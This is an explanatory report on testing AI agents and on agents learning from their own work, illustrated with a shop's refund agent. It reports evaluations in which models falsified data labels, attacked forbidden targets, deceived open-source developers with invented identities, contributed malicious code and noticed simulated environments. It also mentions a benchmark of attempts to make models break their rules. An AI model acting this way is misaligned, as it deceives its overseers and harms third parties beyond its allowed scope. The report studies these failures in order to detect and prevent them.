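For GPT-5.6 Sol, a change to the instructions prevented about four-fifths of the unauthorised transactions. The same change made much less difference overall for Astra and did not reduce its data leaks at all. The shop could test its own approval rules in the same way before a launch to learn whether a rule written for one model is still useful with the next. The percentages do not predict what would happen in real offices, because the designers filled the test offices with traps.

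Finding rare failures takes many runs, even when the scenario is well chosen. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, ran Astra 10,000 times on a simulated research task, and it falsified data labels in 17 of those runs. A team that ran the scenario 100 times would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so a team testing that model would have found the problem almost immediately.

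A scenario also tests only the temptation its designers thought of. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that combined extremely difficult hacking exercises with an easier, forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never attacked it. OpenAI notes that the test covers only two planted services and does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary. Another test of Astra soon supported this caution.

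### Automated auditing agents

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran that test with a version of Petri, an automated auditing tool that Anthropic first developed. A researcher gives Petri a short description of something to investigate. An auditing model turns this into a scenario, writes the user's messages and the tools' results, and adapts to what the tested model does. Another model then scores the transcripts. The researcher doesn't have to write every step, and the auditor can follow up on behaviour that nobody predicted.

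The institute simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. These actions included inventing identities to deceive open-source developers and contributing malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI's test with planted targets had revealed none of this behavior, although both tests were meant to check whether a frustrated model would attack something outside its task.

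Astra's likely behaviour on the real internet is less clear. OpenAI reports that Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the result is much less worrying. But in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their scope. The institute is running further experiments on this.

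There is also some doubt about what an auditor's overall score measures. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned reply. For the 11 models that also had Petri scores, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. The match is surprising because Petri tests for serious misbehaviour in elaborate scenarios, while many WildChat prompts are short and ordinary. Both methods may measure a general tendency that also governs serious misbehaviour, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as poor judgement about what to refuse. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right, so for now a team worried about rare, serious failures should pay more attention to the transcripts than to the score.

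The auditor is a language model too, so it may miss the same possibilities as the model it tests. It also starts from a person's description of what to look for. For the shop, that person would easily think of "Try to get another customer's address", but might not think of a better instruction, such as "See whether the agent confirms an address that the caller guesses".

### Hazard analysis

Safety engineers use more systematic ways to think of such cases. In a hazard analysis, they list the losses they want to prevent, find the actions that could lead to them, and ask how each action could become unsafe. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that engineers use for aircraft and other complex systems, asks what happens if an action is missing, occurs when it should not, occurs at the wrong time, or continues too long or stops too soon. The shop could ask these questions about paying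 a refund:

| How the action could be unsafe | Possible failure | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The payment fails, but the agent tells the customer it succeeded | Check the payment system before sending the closing message |
| Occurs when it should not | The agent believes a fake notice from the courier | Take delivery information only from the courier's own system |
| Occurs at the wrong time | The agent pays before the customer has returned the jacket | Hold the refund until the warehouse scans the parcel |
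| Continues too long | The payment system pays but sends no confirmation, so the agent keeps requesting the refund | Allow only one payment for each approved refund |

The shop can then use fault injection, which is deliberately causing a fault to see how the system responds. Suppose that once in 50,000 refunds, the payment system pays but fails to confirm the payment. This would happen about twice a day in live use, but a replay of 1,000 conversations would have only a 2% chance of including it. A simulated payment system can cause this fault in every test, so the team will quickly learn whether the agent pays twice.

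Huo and colleagues recommend adapting fault injection to agents, along with the related practice of chaos engineering, which disrupts parts of a system to see whether the rest keeps working. They say that most agent frameworks lack the features needed to inject faults, and that no single classification yet covers faults in an agent's tools, memory, security and communication with other agents. Studies have begun to test some of these areas, but a team that wants a full hazard analysis has to compile its own list, and there is little evidence of how many failures such a list would miss.

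Huo and colleagues also suggest borrowing property-based testing. The team writes a rule that should hold in every conversation, and software generates many different cases in search of one that breaks it. Nobody has to work out the right answer for each case, but the choice of rule matters. "Never refund more for an item than the customer paid for it" would have caught the $80 refund for the $60 jacket, while "Never refund more than the customer paid for the order" would have missed it because the whole order had cost $90.

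Hazard analysis relies on the team's imagination as much as the other methods do, because an engineer has to think of the missing confirmation before she can simulate it. But for severe harms, it has the advantage that the team does not need to predict exactly how the agent will go wrong. For example, if the customer database gives the agent an address only after separate software has verified the caller's identity, the agent has no address to check a stranger's guess against, however the stranger words the question.

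## What an agent needs to learn from its own work

Simulation and hazard analysis reduce the number of failures that reach customers, but some still get through. An agent that learned from its own work could at least stop repeating them. Suppose nobody at the shop has noticed that the agent refunds $80 for a jacket that cost $60 after a voucher. To correct this without an engineer, the agent needs an outcome signal, which is any later evidence of whether a run went well. It then has to trace the bad outcome to the step that caused it, write a lesson that covers the right cases, and find it again before the next such refund. Over the following months, it has to keep the lessons that still hold, revise those that don't, and sometimes try a new action. If any of these is missing, the agent keeps overpaying or learns the wrong thing.

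### Evidence that something went wrong

The customer with the jacket is $20 better off and will probably thank the agent. A system that treated thanks as a sign of success would learn to overpay.

Real users' reactions have this problem too. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied logs of people talking to chatbots and found that praise was rare. The messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, and the researchers found examples of users praising models for answering improper requests. Complaints were much more common, but software missed many of them. GPT-4o-mini labelled every user message in about 100 conversations and found only 36% of those that contained feedback. A newer model would probably do better.

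Silence is even harder to interpret. A satisfied user may leave without replying, and some answers provoke reactions more often than others, as *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out. Customers often argue when the agent refuses them a refund but say nothing when it overpays them. An agent that learned only from replies would therefore see mostly complaints about refusals and learn to refuse less.

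Feedback is still useful. In the experiments in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models consistently wrote better revisions when they had the user's feedback, and automatic judges often failed to recognise the answers that had fixed the problem. If a customer writes "I used a voucher, so that's too much", the agent learns both that something was wrong and what it was, but few customers will send such a message.

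The best evidence often arrives late. If the shop's finance staff find the overpayments when they check the accounts at the end of the month, the agent will already have overpaid about 6,000 customers. Somebody also has to match each entry in the accounts to the conversation that produced it.

An agent can judge its own runs immediately, but less accurately. In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Allard, Teinturier and colleagues (2026) had an agent write lessons from practice tasks on a simulated phone and then use them on new tasks. The agent completed 48.3% of the new tasks without lessons, 56.1% with lessons based on true verdicts, and 51.2% with lessons based on its own verdicts, which were right 70% of the time. Relying on its own verdicts therefore lost more than half of the gain. The errors can also build up. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving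 LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that store their own wrong answers with inflated scores and later reuse them.

On some tasks an agent needs little outside help. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), GPT-6 Astra kept notes while attempting physical tasks 20 times each. Telling it the official result after each attempt raised its success rate at installing a gear from 25% to 65%, but lowered it at tightening a nut from 60% to 30%. With so few attempts, chance could explain much of the difference. Its average score over the last five attempts was 71.2 without such notes, 90.0 with notes alone, and 98.0 with notes and official results. An agent can probably see for itself whether a gear is in place, but the refund agent cannot tell from the conversation that $80 is the wrong amount.

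### Finding the step that caused the outcome

Suppose the finance staff do report that the jacket refund was wrong. If the agent blames its payment request, it may write a note to double-check amounts. That note would not help, because the order lookup would still show $80.

Researchers call this problem credit assignment, or failure attribution when the outcome is bad. A single early decision can cause the failure in a trace of dozens or hundreds of steps, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, could name the step at which a group of agents had gone wrong. The models were right in 43–52% of short traces (nine steps on average) and 25–39% of long ones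 (29 steps on average). The percentages imply only about 63 short and 28 long traces, too few to rank the models reliably, but all five were wrong in most of the long traces.

The models may contain more information than appears in their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a small open model, Qwen 7B. The classifier located the failing step in 48% of the short traces, while the model itself, when asked, located it in at most 14%. This method needs labelled failures and access to the model's internals, so a team using a closed model could not use it.

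A correction is more useful than a judgment that the result was right or wrong. If the finance staff report that the refund should have been $60, software can compare the agent's actions with the correct ones and identify the payment request as the action that went wrong. The cause, however, lies earlier, in what the lookup returned.

Sometimes an agent fails at a task without having made a mistake. Suppose the shop has two services for tracking parcels, one that works 90% of the time and one that works 60%. The agent sensibly picks the better service, but the service times out, and the agent writes a note to use the other in future. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 11 models and 256 invented tasks, each with a more reliable and a less reliable tool. After the better tool failed by chance, a model wrote a lesson. A new session of the same model then read the lesson,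 along with both tools' full records, and chose a tool for the next run. It chose the worse one 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note instead.

Most of the effect came from tasks with no note in the record that failures were independent, so a reader could reasonably suspect a continuing fault. The effect was below ten percentage points for five of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The 11.6% fell to 3.1% when the writing instructions were the same after success and failure and the model could write that nothing needed to change. The shop could also wait to store a lesson until several runs support it, but the agent would then learn more slowly.

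### Wording the lesson

The agent could write at least three lessons about the jacket. "Refund $60 on this order" will never be useful again. "Refund less than the listed price" would make the agent underpay everyone who bought at full price. "When an order includes a discount, refund what the customer paid for the item" is about right.

Lessons that are too broad seem to do the most damage. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) compared an agent with and without the notes it wrote after individual runs. Many notes helped on similar tasks but did harm on tasks just outside the range where the lesson applied, and broad, vague notes did more harm than specific ones.

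The agent usually has to generalise from one example, which may not contain enough information. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents learn in unfamiliar environments, reports a case in which a definitive rule in an agent's instructions was based on incomplete evidence. It suggests linking each rule to the runs behind it so that the agent can recheck the evidence. With the model Kimi K3, keeping full records of past runs worked better overall than methods that condensed them into rules. Allard and colleagues found the opposite on their phone tasks, where an agent shown raw past runs scored 46.4%, slightly worse than one shown nothing. It is unclear which approach is better in general. Full records preserve details that a summary might leave out, but take up much more of the model's input.

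### Finding the lesson in time

The lesson about discounts has to enter the model's input before the agent requests the payment. But the customer's first message mentions only a broken zip. If the agent searches its memory only at the start, it will find notes about zips. The voucher appears only after the order lookup, so the agent needs to search again then.

Loading every note would avoid this problem, but too many notes can make the agent perform worse. When Allard and colleagues gave the agent randomly chosen lessons, performance peaked at around 40–60 lessons and then fell. The agent did better with twenty lessons that a language model had picked for relevance than with any number of random ones. Those twenty lessons still increased the total cost of running the agent by 40%, partly because the agent's input included them at every step.

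Retrieving too little can also be harmful. In *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) gave an agent tips from earlier work on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. Whether the tips helped depended on the retrieval settings. The agent completed 69.6% of tasks without tips, 66.7% with tips from only the three most similar earlier tasks, and 72.0% with a stricter similarity threshold but no limit on the number of earlier tasks.

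### Keeping lessons and revising them

Suppose the shop's software deletes notes that the agent has not used for three months. A note about returning Christmas presents without a receipt would disappear in spring, and the agent would repeat its mistakes the following January. Repeatedly rewriting notes can also corrupt them.

Other notes last too long, such as the agent's note to wait a day before refunding missing parcels. If the courier that made the delay necessary fixes its system, every customer with a missing parcel will wait an extra day for nothing. The refunds will still go through in the right amounts, so a verdict on each run would not show that the note is out of date.

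*PACMI* (2026) points out that an ordinary search for relevant notes will still return an outdated note if it matches the customer's request. The note may also agree with everything the agent has experienced so far. *GLOVE* (2026) adds that when an outdated note causes a failure, feedback at the end of a long run does not show which note was responsible.

Models are not good at noticing such changes themselves. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios in which new information conflicts with something the model has stored. The models often accepted outdated assumptions in a user's question and had trouble recognising when one change should invalidate related memories. For example, if a customer tells the refund agent that she has moved abroad, the agent should also stop relying on its notes about her usual courier and currency.

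The shop could give the courier note an expiry date. But to find out whether the note is still needed, the agent would have to refund some customers without waiting.

### Trying something else

An agent's records show what happened after the action it took, but not what would have happened if it had acted differently. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) describes this limit for systems that learn from logged choices, such as which news articles to show a reader. If the refund agent always offers a refund for a broken zip, no number of traces will show how many customers would have preferred a free repair.

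The agent cannot go back and offer the repair instead, because it has already paid the money and the customer has left. Some methods retry a task until it succeeds and then compare the failed and successful attempts. Allard and colleagues point out that this is impossible where tasks "cannot be retried", as in most deployments. The shop can only try the two offers on different customers. Offering repairs to 1% of customers would produce about 1,000 results a day, provided somebody recorded which offer each customer received and what she chose. It is reasonable to test a repair offer this way, but the shop should not test paying refunds before the returned goods arrive on real customers.

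Learning can make an agent less likely to try anything new, which *APEX* (2026) calls "exploration collapse". Agents improve early and then settle into a narrow routine, and their average results can stay high enough to hide the problem. In *Learn2Play Bench*, the best human player's maximum score was higher than any agent's, because people tried more varied strategies while agents more often repeated what had worked.

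Allard and colleagues found a related problem. In their main experiment, the agent did all the practice tasks before using any of its lessons, and then completed 56.1% of the new tasks. When it used earlier lessons while gathering more, it did better on the practice tasks but completed only 50.7% of the new tasks. They suggest that an agent with guidance makes fewer and narrower mistakes, so its later lessons cover less. The test had only 76 tasks, each run three times, but the result matters because a deployed agent that learns continually has to use its lessons while gathering more.

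### How one system learns from feedback

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, describe a system that handles most of these steps without changing the model's weights. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested, Spark. In the refund agent, it would work like this:

1. The agent searches its memory during the conversation. A reminder tells it to search before it answers, to search again if the situation changes, and to reread any matching rule before it takes an important action such as making a payment.
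2. The software does not save anything that the agent tries to write to memory during the conversation. This keeps confident mistakes out of the store.
3. After the conversation, the agent receives feedback, reviews what happened and writes a rule. It also rates the older rules it retrieved.
4. If the agent received the correct actions, software checks that the rule includes every critical detail, such as amounts and product names. It rejects the rule if anything is missing.

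The form of the rule depends on the feedback. After a successful run, the agent writes "WHEN [situation], THEN [action that worked]." If it learns only that the run failed, it writes what to avoid, such as "WHEN a customer returns one item from an order with a voucher, do NOT refund the listed price." If it also receives the correct actions, it can write "THEN refund the amount she paid for the item." This rule is much more useful, because ruling out $80 leaves every other amount possible.

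The agent stores each rule with a title and a question that a future agent might ask while handling the same situation. A later search can then match on the question even if the customer uses different words.

### The banking experiment

Tablan and colleagues tested an agent on 97 customer-service tasks from the banking section of τ-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. The bank's rules are spread over about 700 documents, and the agent starts without any of them. A run succeeds if the bank's database is in the right state at the end.

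Every agent, including the control agent, which had no memory, could search all the documents, so any improvement came from the memory and not from access to the bank's policies. Each agent attempted all 97 tasks once per round, for four rounds.

| | No memory | Verdict after each run | Verdict, plus correct actions after failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, success over all four rounds | 6.4% | 10.3% | 17.0% |
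| Mistral Large, tasks solved in round four | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| Mistral Large, tasks solved at least once | 13 | 16 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, success over all four rounds | 24.8% | not tested | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, tasks solved at least once | 40 | not tested | 62 |

For Mistral Large, verdicts alone raised the success rate to 1.6 times that of the control agent, and corrections raised it to 2.6 times. These averages include the first round, which began with an empty memory. The three versions solved 6, 5 and 9 tasks in that round. In the fourth round, the agent with corrections solved more than three times as many tasks as the control.

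The evidence for learning from verdicts alone is weaker than the ratio suggests. The agent gained 3.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 7.2) and solved only three more tasks than the control. With corrections, it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the control never solved.

Corrections often failed to help. Mistral Large never solved 65 of the 97 tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 never solved 35, although they received the correct actions after each of their first three failures. An agent given the right answer can still write the rule badly, fail to find it, or misapply it. Some of the difficulty also comes from the tasks. Tablan and colleagues report that the best models in earlier published tests succeeded only about 40% of the time, even with the right documents in their instructions.

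Mistral Large also lost some of what it had gained. With corrections, it repeated 65% of its successes in the next round, about the same as the control's 61%. The version that received only verdicts repeated 88%, possibly because most of the tasks it had solved already suited it. Claude Sonnet 5 with corrections kept 83%, compared with 70% for its control.

The researchers then froze the memories that the two models had built from corrections and had each model use the other's. Mistral Large's success rate rose from 6.4% to 28.9%, which was higher than it had reached with its own memory, even in the fourth round. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 31.4% with the weaker model's rules. If a shop's instructions stop working when it changes models, at least some of the agent's lessons would still help the new model.

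### What the agent learned

All the later rounds used the same 97 tasks, and a rule written from a correction contains the exact actions that solve one of them, so the agent could be looking up answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, so the agent has to recognise the situation, and that another model can use the rules. The first point is fair, but the second is weaker because the other model faced the same tasks, and a stored answer would help it too.

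The first round is more informative. By the last tasks in that round, the agent's memory held lessons from most of the others, but both models did about as well as their controls on first attempts. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on a separate rule. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn from recurring situations, but not whether its lessons help with different ones. Learning from recurring situations is still valuable to the shop, where the voucher mistake happens 200 times a day.

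The feedback was also free of errors, and the system depends on this. Under its instructions, the agent must label rules from successes and corrections as verified, and must never contradict or weaken them. If finance staff gave the agent 1,000 corrections a day and 2% were wrong, it could write 20 wrong rules a day that it must treat as certain. The researchers say that other parts of Spark deal with unreliable feedback, but this experiment did not test them.

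An independent replication would be especially useful because the company sells the memory system. The company has released the test software and data, which makes replication easier. The researchers ran each version only once, so they could not measure how much the results would vary across repeats of the whole experiment.

### What other systems store

Experiential Reflective Learning and the method of Fang and colleagues, both from March 2026, also write lessons from past runs. They differ from Spark in what they store and how much feedback they need.

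| System | What it stores | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Spark, as Tablan and colleagues tested it | Rules about what to do or avoid in a given situation | A verdict on each run; it learns more from correct actions |
| Experiential Reflective Learning, by Allard and colleagues | An analysis of why the run succeeded or failed, with a trigger and a recommended action | A verdict on each run; it works less well with the agent's own judgement |
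| Trajectory-informed memory, by Fang and colleagues | Tips on strategy, recovery and efficiency, each with concrete steps and a link to the original run | A verdict if one is available; otherwise it infers the outcome from the agent's written reasoning |

The tips cover things that a verdict alone would miss. If the refund agent looks up the same order three times before paying the right amount, the run counts as a success, but Fang and colleagues' method can still produce a tip to look it up once. If a payment fails and the agent finds and fixes the cause, the method can store how the agent recovered. The method also splits long runs into parts, so a lesson about logging in to one app can help with another.

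Both methods improved results on new tasks, but in both main experiments the researchers collected all the lessons before the test. Fang and colleagues compared types of tip and ways of retrieving them, but not results with and without verdicts, so it is unclear how much worse their method performs when it has to infer outcomes.

The loss could be large for mistakes like the jacket refund, where the agent never expresses doubt. A method that relied on the agent's reasoning would probably classify that run as a success and might store a tip to refund the listed price.

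## Whether the model's weights must change

Tablan and colleagues tested a memory system that improved an agent without changing its model's weights. Some researchers expect notes and longer inputs to be enough for most jobs. Others think an agent will not properly learn a job until its experience changes the weights.

### What training could add to a memory store

Some skills are hard to put into words. An experienced shop employee may see at a glance whether a seam split from a defect or from wear, but she would struggle to write down how she knows. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, makes this point in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He compares an agent learning from notes to a saxophone class in which each student plays once, writes down what went wrong and passes the notes to a student who has never held a saxophone.

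A skill in the weights also needs no retrieval, and it takes up no space in the model's input.

That space takes a lot of memory. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, an open model, stores 320 kilobytes for every token (a word or part of a word) in its input. An input of one million tokens would need about 320 gigabytes, while the model's weights, which were trained on 15 trillion tokens, need only 140. Newer designs use less memory per token, but at 1,500 tokens per conversation, a million tokens would cover only 667 conversations, or about ten minutes of the shop's traffic.

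Training is a poor way to store some lessons. In Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, Arjun Karanam would keep a fact such as a company's delisting in the harness and one user's preferences in the context, though his company, Trajectory, sells software for training agents on their own work. He would train the model on problems that affect everyone, such as a tool it keeps misusing. By this rule, the shop's note about the slow courier belongs in the memory store.

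### Why new training damages old skills

A neural network uses the same weights for many tasks, so changing them for one task can change its answers on another, even if the network has only two weights.

Suppose a model uses two features, a split seam and scuff marks, to classify damage in photographs as a defect or wear. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not. The model multiplies each feature by its own weight and adds the results to get a score. A positive score means a defect, and a negative score means wear. Both weights start at 1, so a jacket with a split seam and no scuffs scores 1 and is correctly classified as having a defect.

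Then the shop starts selling shoes. A shoe with a split seam and scuffs scores 2, but staff have judged it worn out, so it should score −1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the size of its feature in the example. Both features are equally present in the shoe, so training lowers each weight by 1.5 to bring the score down by 3.

| Training | Seam weight | Scuff weight | Jacket (should be 1) | Shoe (should be −1) |
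|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shoe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| On the shoe only | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| On the shoe and the jacket | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

The model now gets the shoe right but classifies the defective jacket as worn out, although nobody trained it on a jacket. Weights of 1 and −2 give the right score in both cases, so the model had enough capacity for both skills. Training on the shoe alone did not find these weights because nothing in the new data penalised the damage to the jacket's score.

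A large language model has billions of weights, and engineers cannot look up which ones a skill depends on. Researchers first saw catastrophic forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, it still affects large language models. Some evidence suggests that larger models forget more.

### Ways to reduce forgetting

The most direct remedy is to keep old examples in the training data, as in the table's last row. Pioneer Agent does this with its replayed data. But the shop would have to keep old customers' conversations for as long as it wanted to train on them. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) mentions an alternative in which the model writes its own practice examples of earlier tasks.

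Another approach, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. The shop can restore the original model by removing the adapter. But the adapter affects every answer while it is active, and a second round of training can overwrite what the adapter learned in the first. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but could not turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

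Reinforcement learning, which makes a model's actions more likely when they earn a high reward, seems to cause less forgetting than training a model to copy example answers. Fallah and colleagues cite two 2025 studies suggesting that this is because reinforcement learning changes relatively few of the weights and shifts the model's output probabilities less.

Google's Titans design, which Transformer also describes, keeps the core model frozen and stores new learning in a small memory module that updates its own weights whenever its input is surprising. This is a compromise between notes and full retraining, since the lessons are stored in weights that are separate from those that hold the model's general abilities.

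Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is much more optimistic than most. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" using ideas from an algorithm that he and Javed call continual backprop. The two have founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build a trillion-parameter system that learns continually. They have not built it yet, so his claim is still a prediction for models of that size.

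### Other costs of changing the weights

If the shop uses a closed model, it cannot train it, because only the provider can change the weights. Karanam advises companies to get used to running open-weight models, but concedes that switching raises dozens of other problems, including security and access controls. The shop would also need its own training hardware and engineers who could tell when training had gone wrong.

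Each update also makes earlier safety tests less informative. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, an opinion piece, argues that tests before release show only what a model could do on the day of the test. If a company replaced its model every five hours, it would have replaced the model about 33 times by the end of a week-long test. Adding notes to a memory store also changes an agent's behaviour, but the problem is milder because a reviewer can read the notes and can't read a change to millions of weights.

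Privacy is also harder to protect. If a customer asks the shop to delete her data, staff can remove any note about her from the memory store in seconds. To remove her conversation from the weights, the shop would have to go back to a version from before it trained on the conversation and repeat the later training without it. Until then, the model might reveal details of her order to someone else. Karanam suggests training instead on synthetic conversations that resemble the real ones. This should reduce the risk if the synthetic conversations do not reproduce real customers' details.

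### Training on runs that happen only once

A live agent gets one attempt at each conversation. This rules out GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm that has a model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. CLaaS, short for "continual learning as a service", is a system designed for single attempts. It works as follows:

1. The agent sends its requests to an ordinary chat interface. Connecting an existing harness takes one line of code.
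2. After each response, a verifier assigns a reward, and the system stores the example in a replay buffer with room for 512 examples.
3. A separate process waits until the buffer contains at least 32 examples, then draws 32 at random and uses them to update a LoRA adapter.
4. The server loads the new adapter while the agent keeps working.
5. Each example stays available for a fixed number of updates, usually 25 or 50, and then the system discards it.

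Training runs asynchronously, at the same time as the agent's work, so users do not have to wait for it. In the experiment, one chip ran the model and another trained it. An update took 5–10 seconds, while the agent took 30–60 seconds per scenario.

The buffer lets the system learn several times from each example, which matters when examples are scarce. But the examples become stale, because an earlier version of the model produced them. The system corrects for this by dividing each token's probability under the current version by its probability under the earlier one. Two of the three algorithms that Fallah and colleagues tested limit how much an old success can change the model. Once the ratio for a token in a successful response passes 1.2, meaning the token has become more than 20% more likely, they stop using that response to make the token more likely still.

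The third algorithm, self-distillation, gets more information from each example. A slowly changing copy of the model, the "teacher", receives the verifier's feedback on a response, such as a message that the response broke the rules. Training then moves the live model's token probabilities towards the teacher's, without giving the live model the feedback. This provides guidance on every token, whereas the reward alone is one number for the whole response.

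### How well CLaaS worked

Fallah and colleagues tested CLaaS on IH-Challenge, a benchmark in which a model must obey several rules while a user tries to make it break them. For example, the model might have to keep a code word secret and write in formal English. A second model played the user and had up to three attempts per scenario, changing its approach after each failure. A program checked every response against the rules.

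The model, Qwen3-8B, worked through 100 scenarios in five groups of 20. After each group, the researchers saved a copy of the model and tested it on all five groups. They ran each method nine times. The comparison method kept the weights frozen and put the records of earlier attacks, with the verifier's feedback, into the model's input.

| Method | Average score on groups not yet seen | Average loss on earlier groups | Final score on all groups |
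|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 27.2% |
| Earlier attacks in the input | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

Each score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model followed its rules. The most impressive is self-distillation's 61.2%, because it comes from scenarios the model had not yet trained on. The model learned from at most 300 examples, three for each scenario. Reusing the examples was important, since self-distillation's final score was only 45.3% when the system discarded them after a single update.

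The paper concludes that changing the weights works better than learning from the input, and reports that self-distillation achieves three times the final score. But the comparison method was weak. It pasted raw records into the input, dropped the oldest ones when the input reached 20,000 tokens, and finished slightly below the untrained model. CLaaS outperformed this method, which is much easier than outperforming a searchable store of rules like the one Tablan and colleagues tested.

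The forgetting results show that the model retained most of its resistance to earlier attacks, but they don't show whether it got worse at mathematics or started refusing reasonable requests. The refund agent, for example, could learn to resist fake courier notices by distrusting real ones as well.

A live service might also have trouble finding the right settings. The researchers chose theirs by manual search, using trial runs before the main evaluation. REINFORCE++ improved when examples were kept in the buffer longer, up to 25 updates, but at 50 its training collapsed. The shop has only one stream of customers, so it can't repeat the same month with different settings to find that limit.

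### Learning from millions of users

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains models on its users' behaviour. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that she rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

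0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets more reward by showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated but uses the same idea. The company sends a new version to users and collects the data for the next update within two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Nearly all the benefit came from showing fewer bad suggestions, which is useful for programmers but a limited kind of learning.

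Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the company collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights, and tests the new version before releasing it. The gains in live comparisons using Composer 1.5 were small. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

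Cursor can do this partly because it controls its models' weights. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, two later versions, Composer 2 and 2.5, started from the open weights of another company's model, Kimi 2.5.

The amount of data is a bigger obstacle for the shop. It handles 150 million tokens a day, so it would take about a week to collect one billion, and Cursor uses billions for each update. Cursor needs large batches because users' behaviour is a noisy signal. CLaaS learned from 300 examples, but it had a program that judged every response correctly and feedback that the teacher could use. The shop's usual evidence is noisy and much closer to Cursor's, since a customer who thanks the agent may have received too much money.

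### The case that agents must learn on the job

Patel starts with how AI companies train agents. They have a model attempt a task thousands of times, check each result automatically, and reinforce whatever worked. He argues that besides checking results automatically, the company needs to restart the task from the same point over and over. It can run a thousand identical copies of a coding task, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its real checkout page.

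Companies can build copies of websites, and Patel expects this to solve most of the problem for computer use. But nobody can repeat a court case or a year of running a business a thousand times. He argues that an agent doing such work has to learn from a small amount of real experience and, because its input cannot grow forever, must eventually compress what it has learned into its weights.

As evidence, he says that progress in computer use has been slow. But in Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the head of Anthropic estimates that scores on OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, rose from about 15% to 65–70% in 15 months. The argument about court cases and businesses depends instead on whether skills learned from repeatable tasks carry over to unrepeatable ones, which Patel calls an open question.

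Patel also acknowledges that training on small amounts of data is currently difficult. Systems such as Cursor's learn the same thing from millions of people, whereas an agent in one company needs to learn how that company works. One solution he suggests is a form of self-distillation, which trains the model to make the same predictions when its accumulated experience is removed from the input. CLaaS provides early evidence that a version of this works on a narrow task. A more speculative idea, which he calls "dreaming", is for the model to build simulations of its work and train on them. Unlike Anthropic's feature of the same name, this would change the weights.

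Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also sees the lack of continual learning as a major bottleneck, according to Transformer. Beren Millidge, technology chief at the AI company Zyphra, considers it less of an obstacle. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, he was asked in September what technical problem might stop AI from transforming the world by 2036. He answered that continual learning might remain unsolved and models might also fail to generalise, but he thought this combination unlikely.

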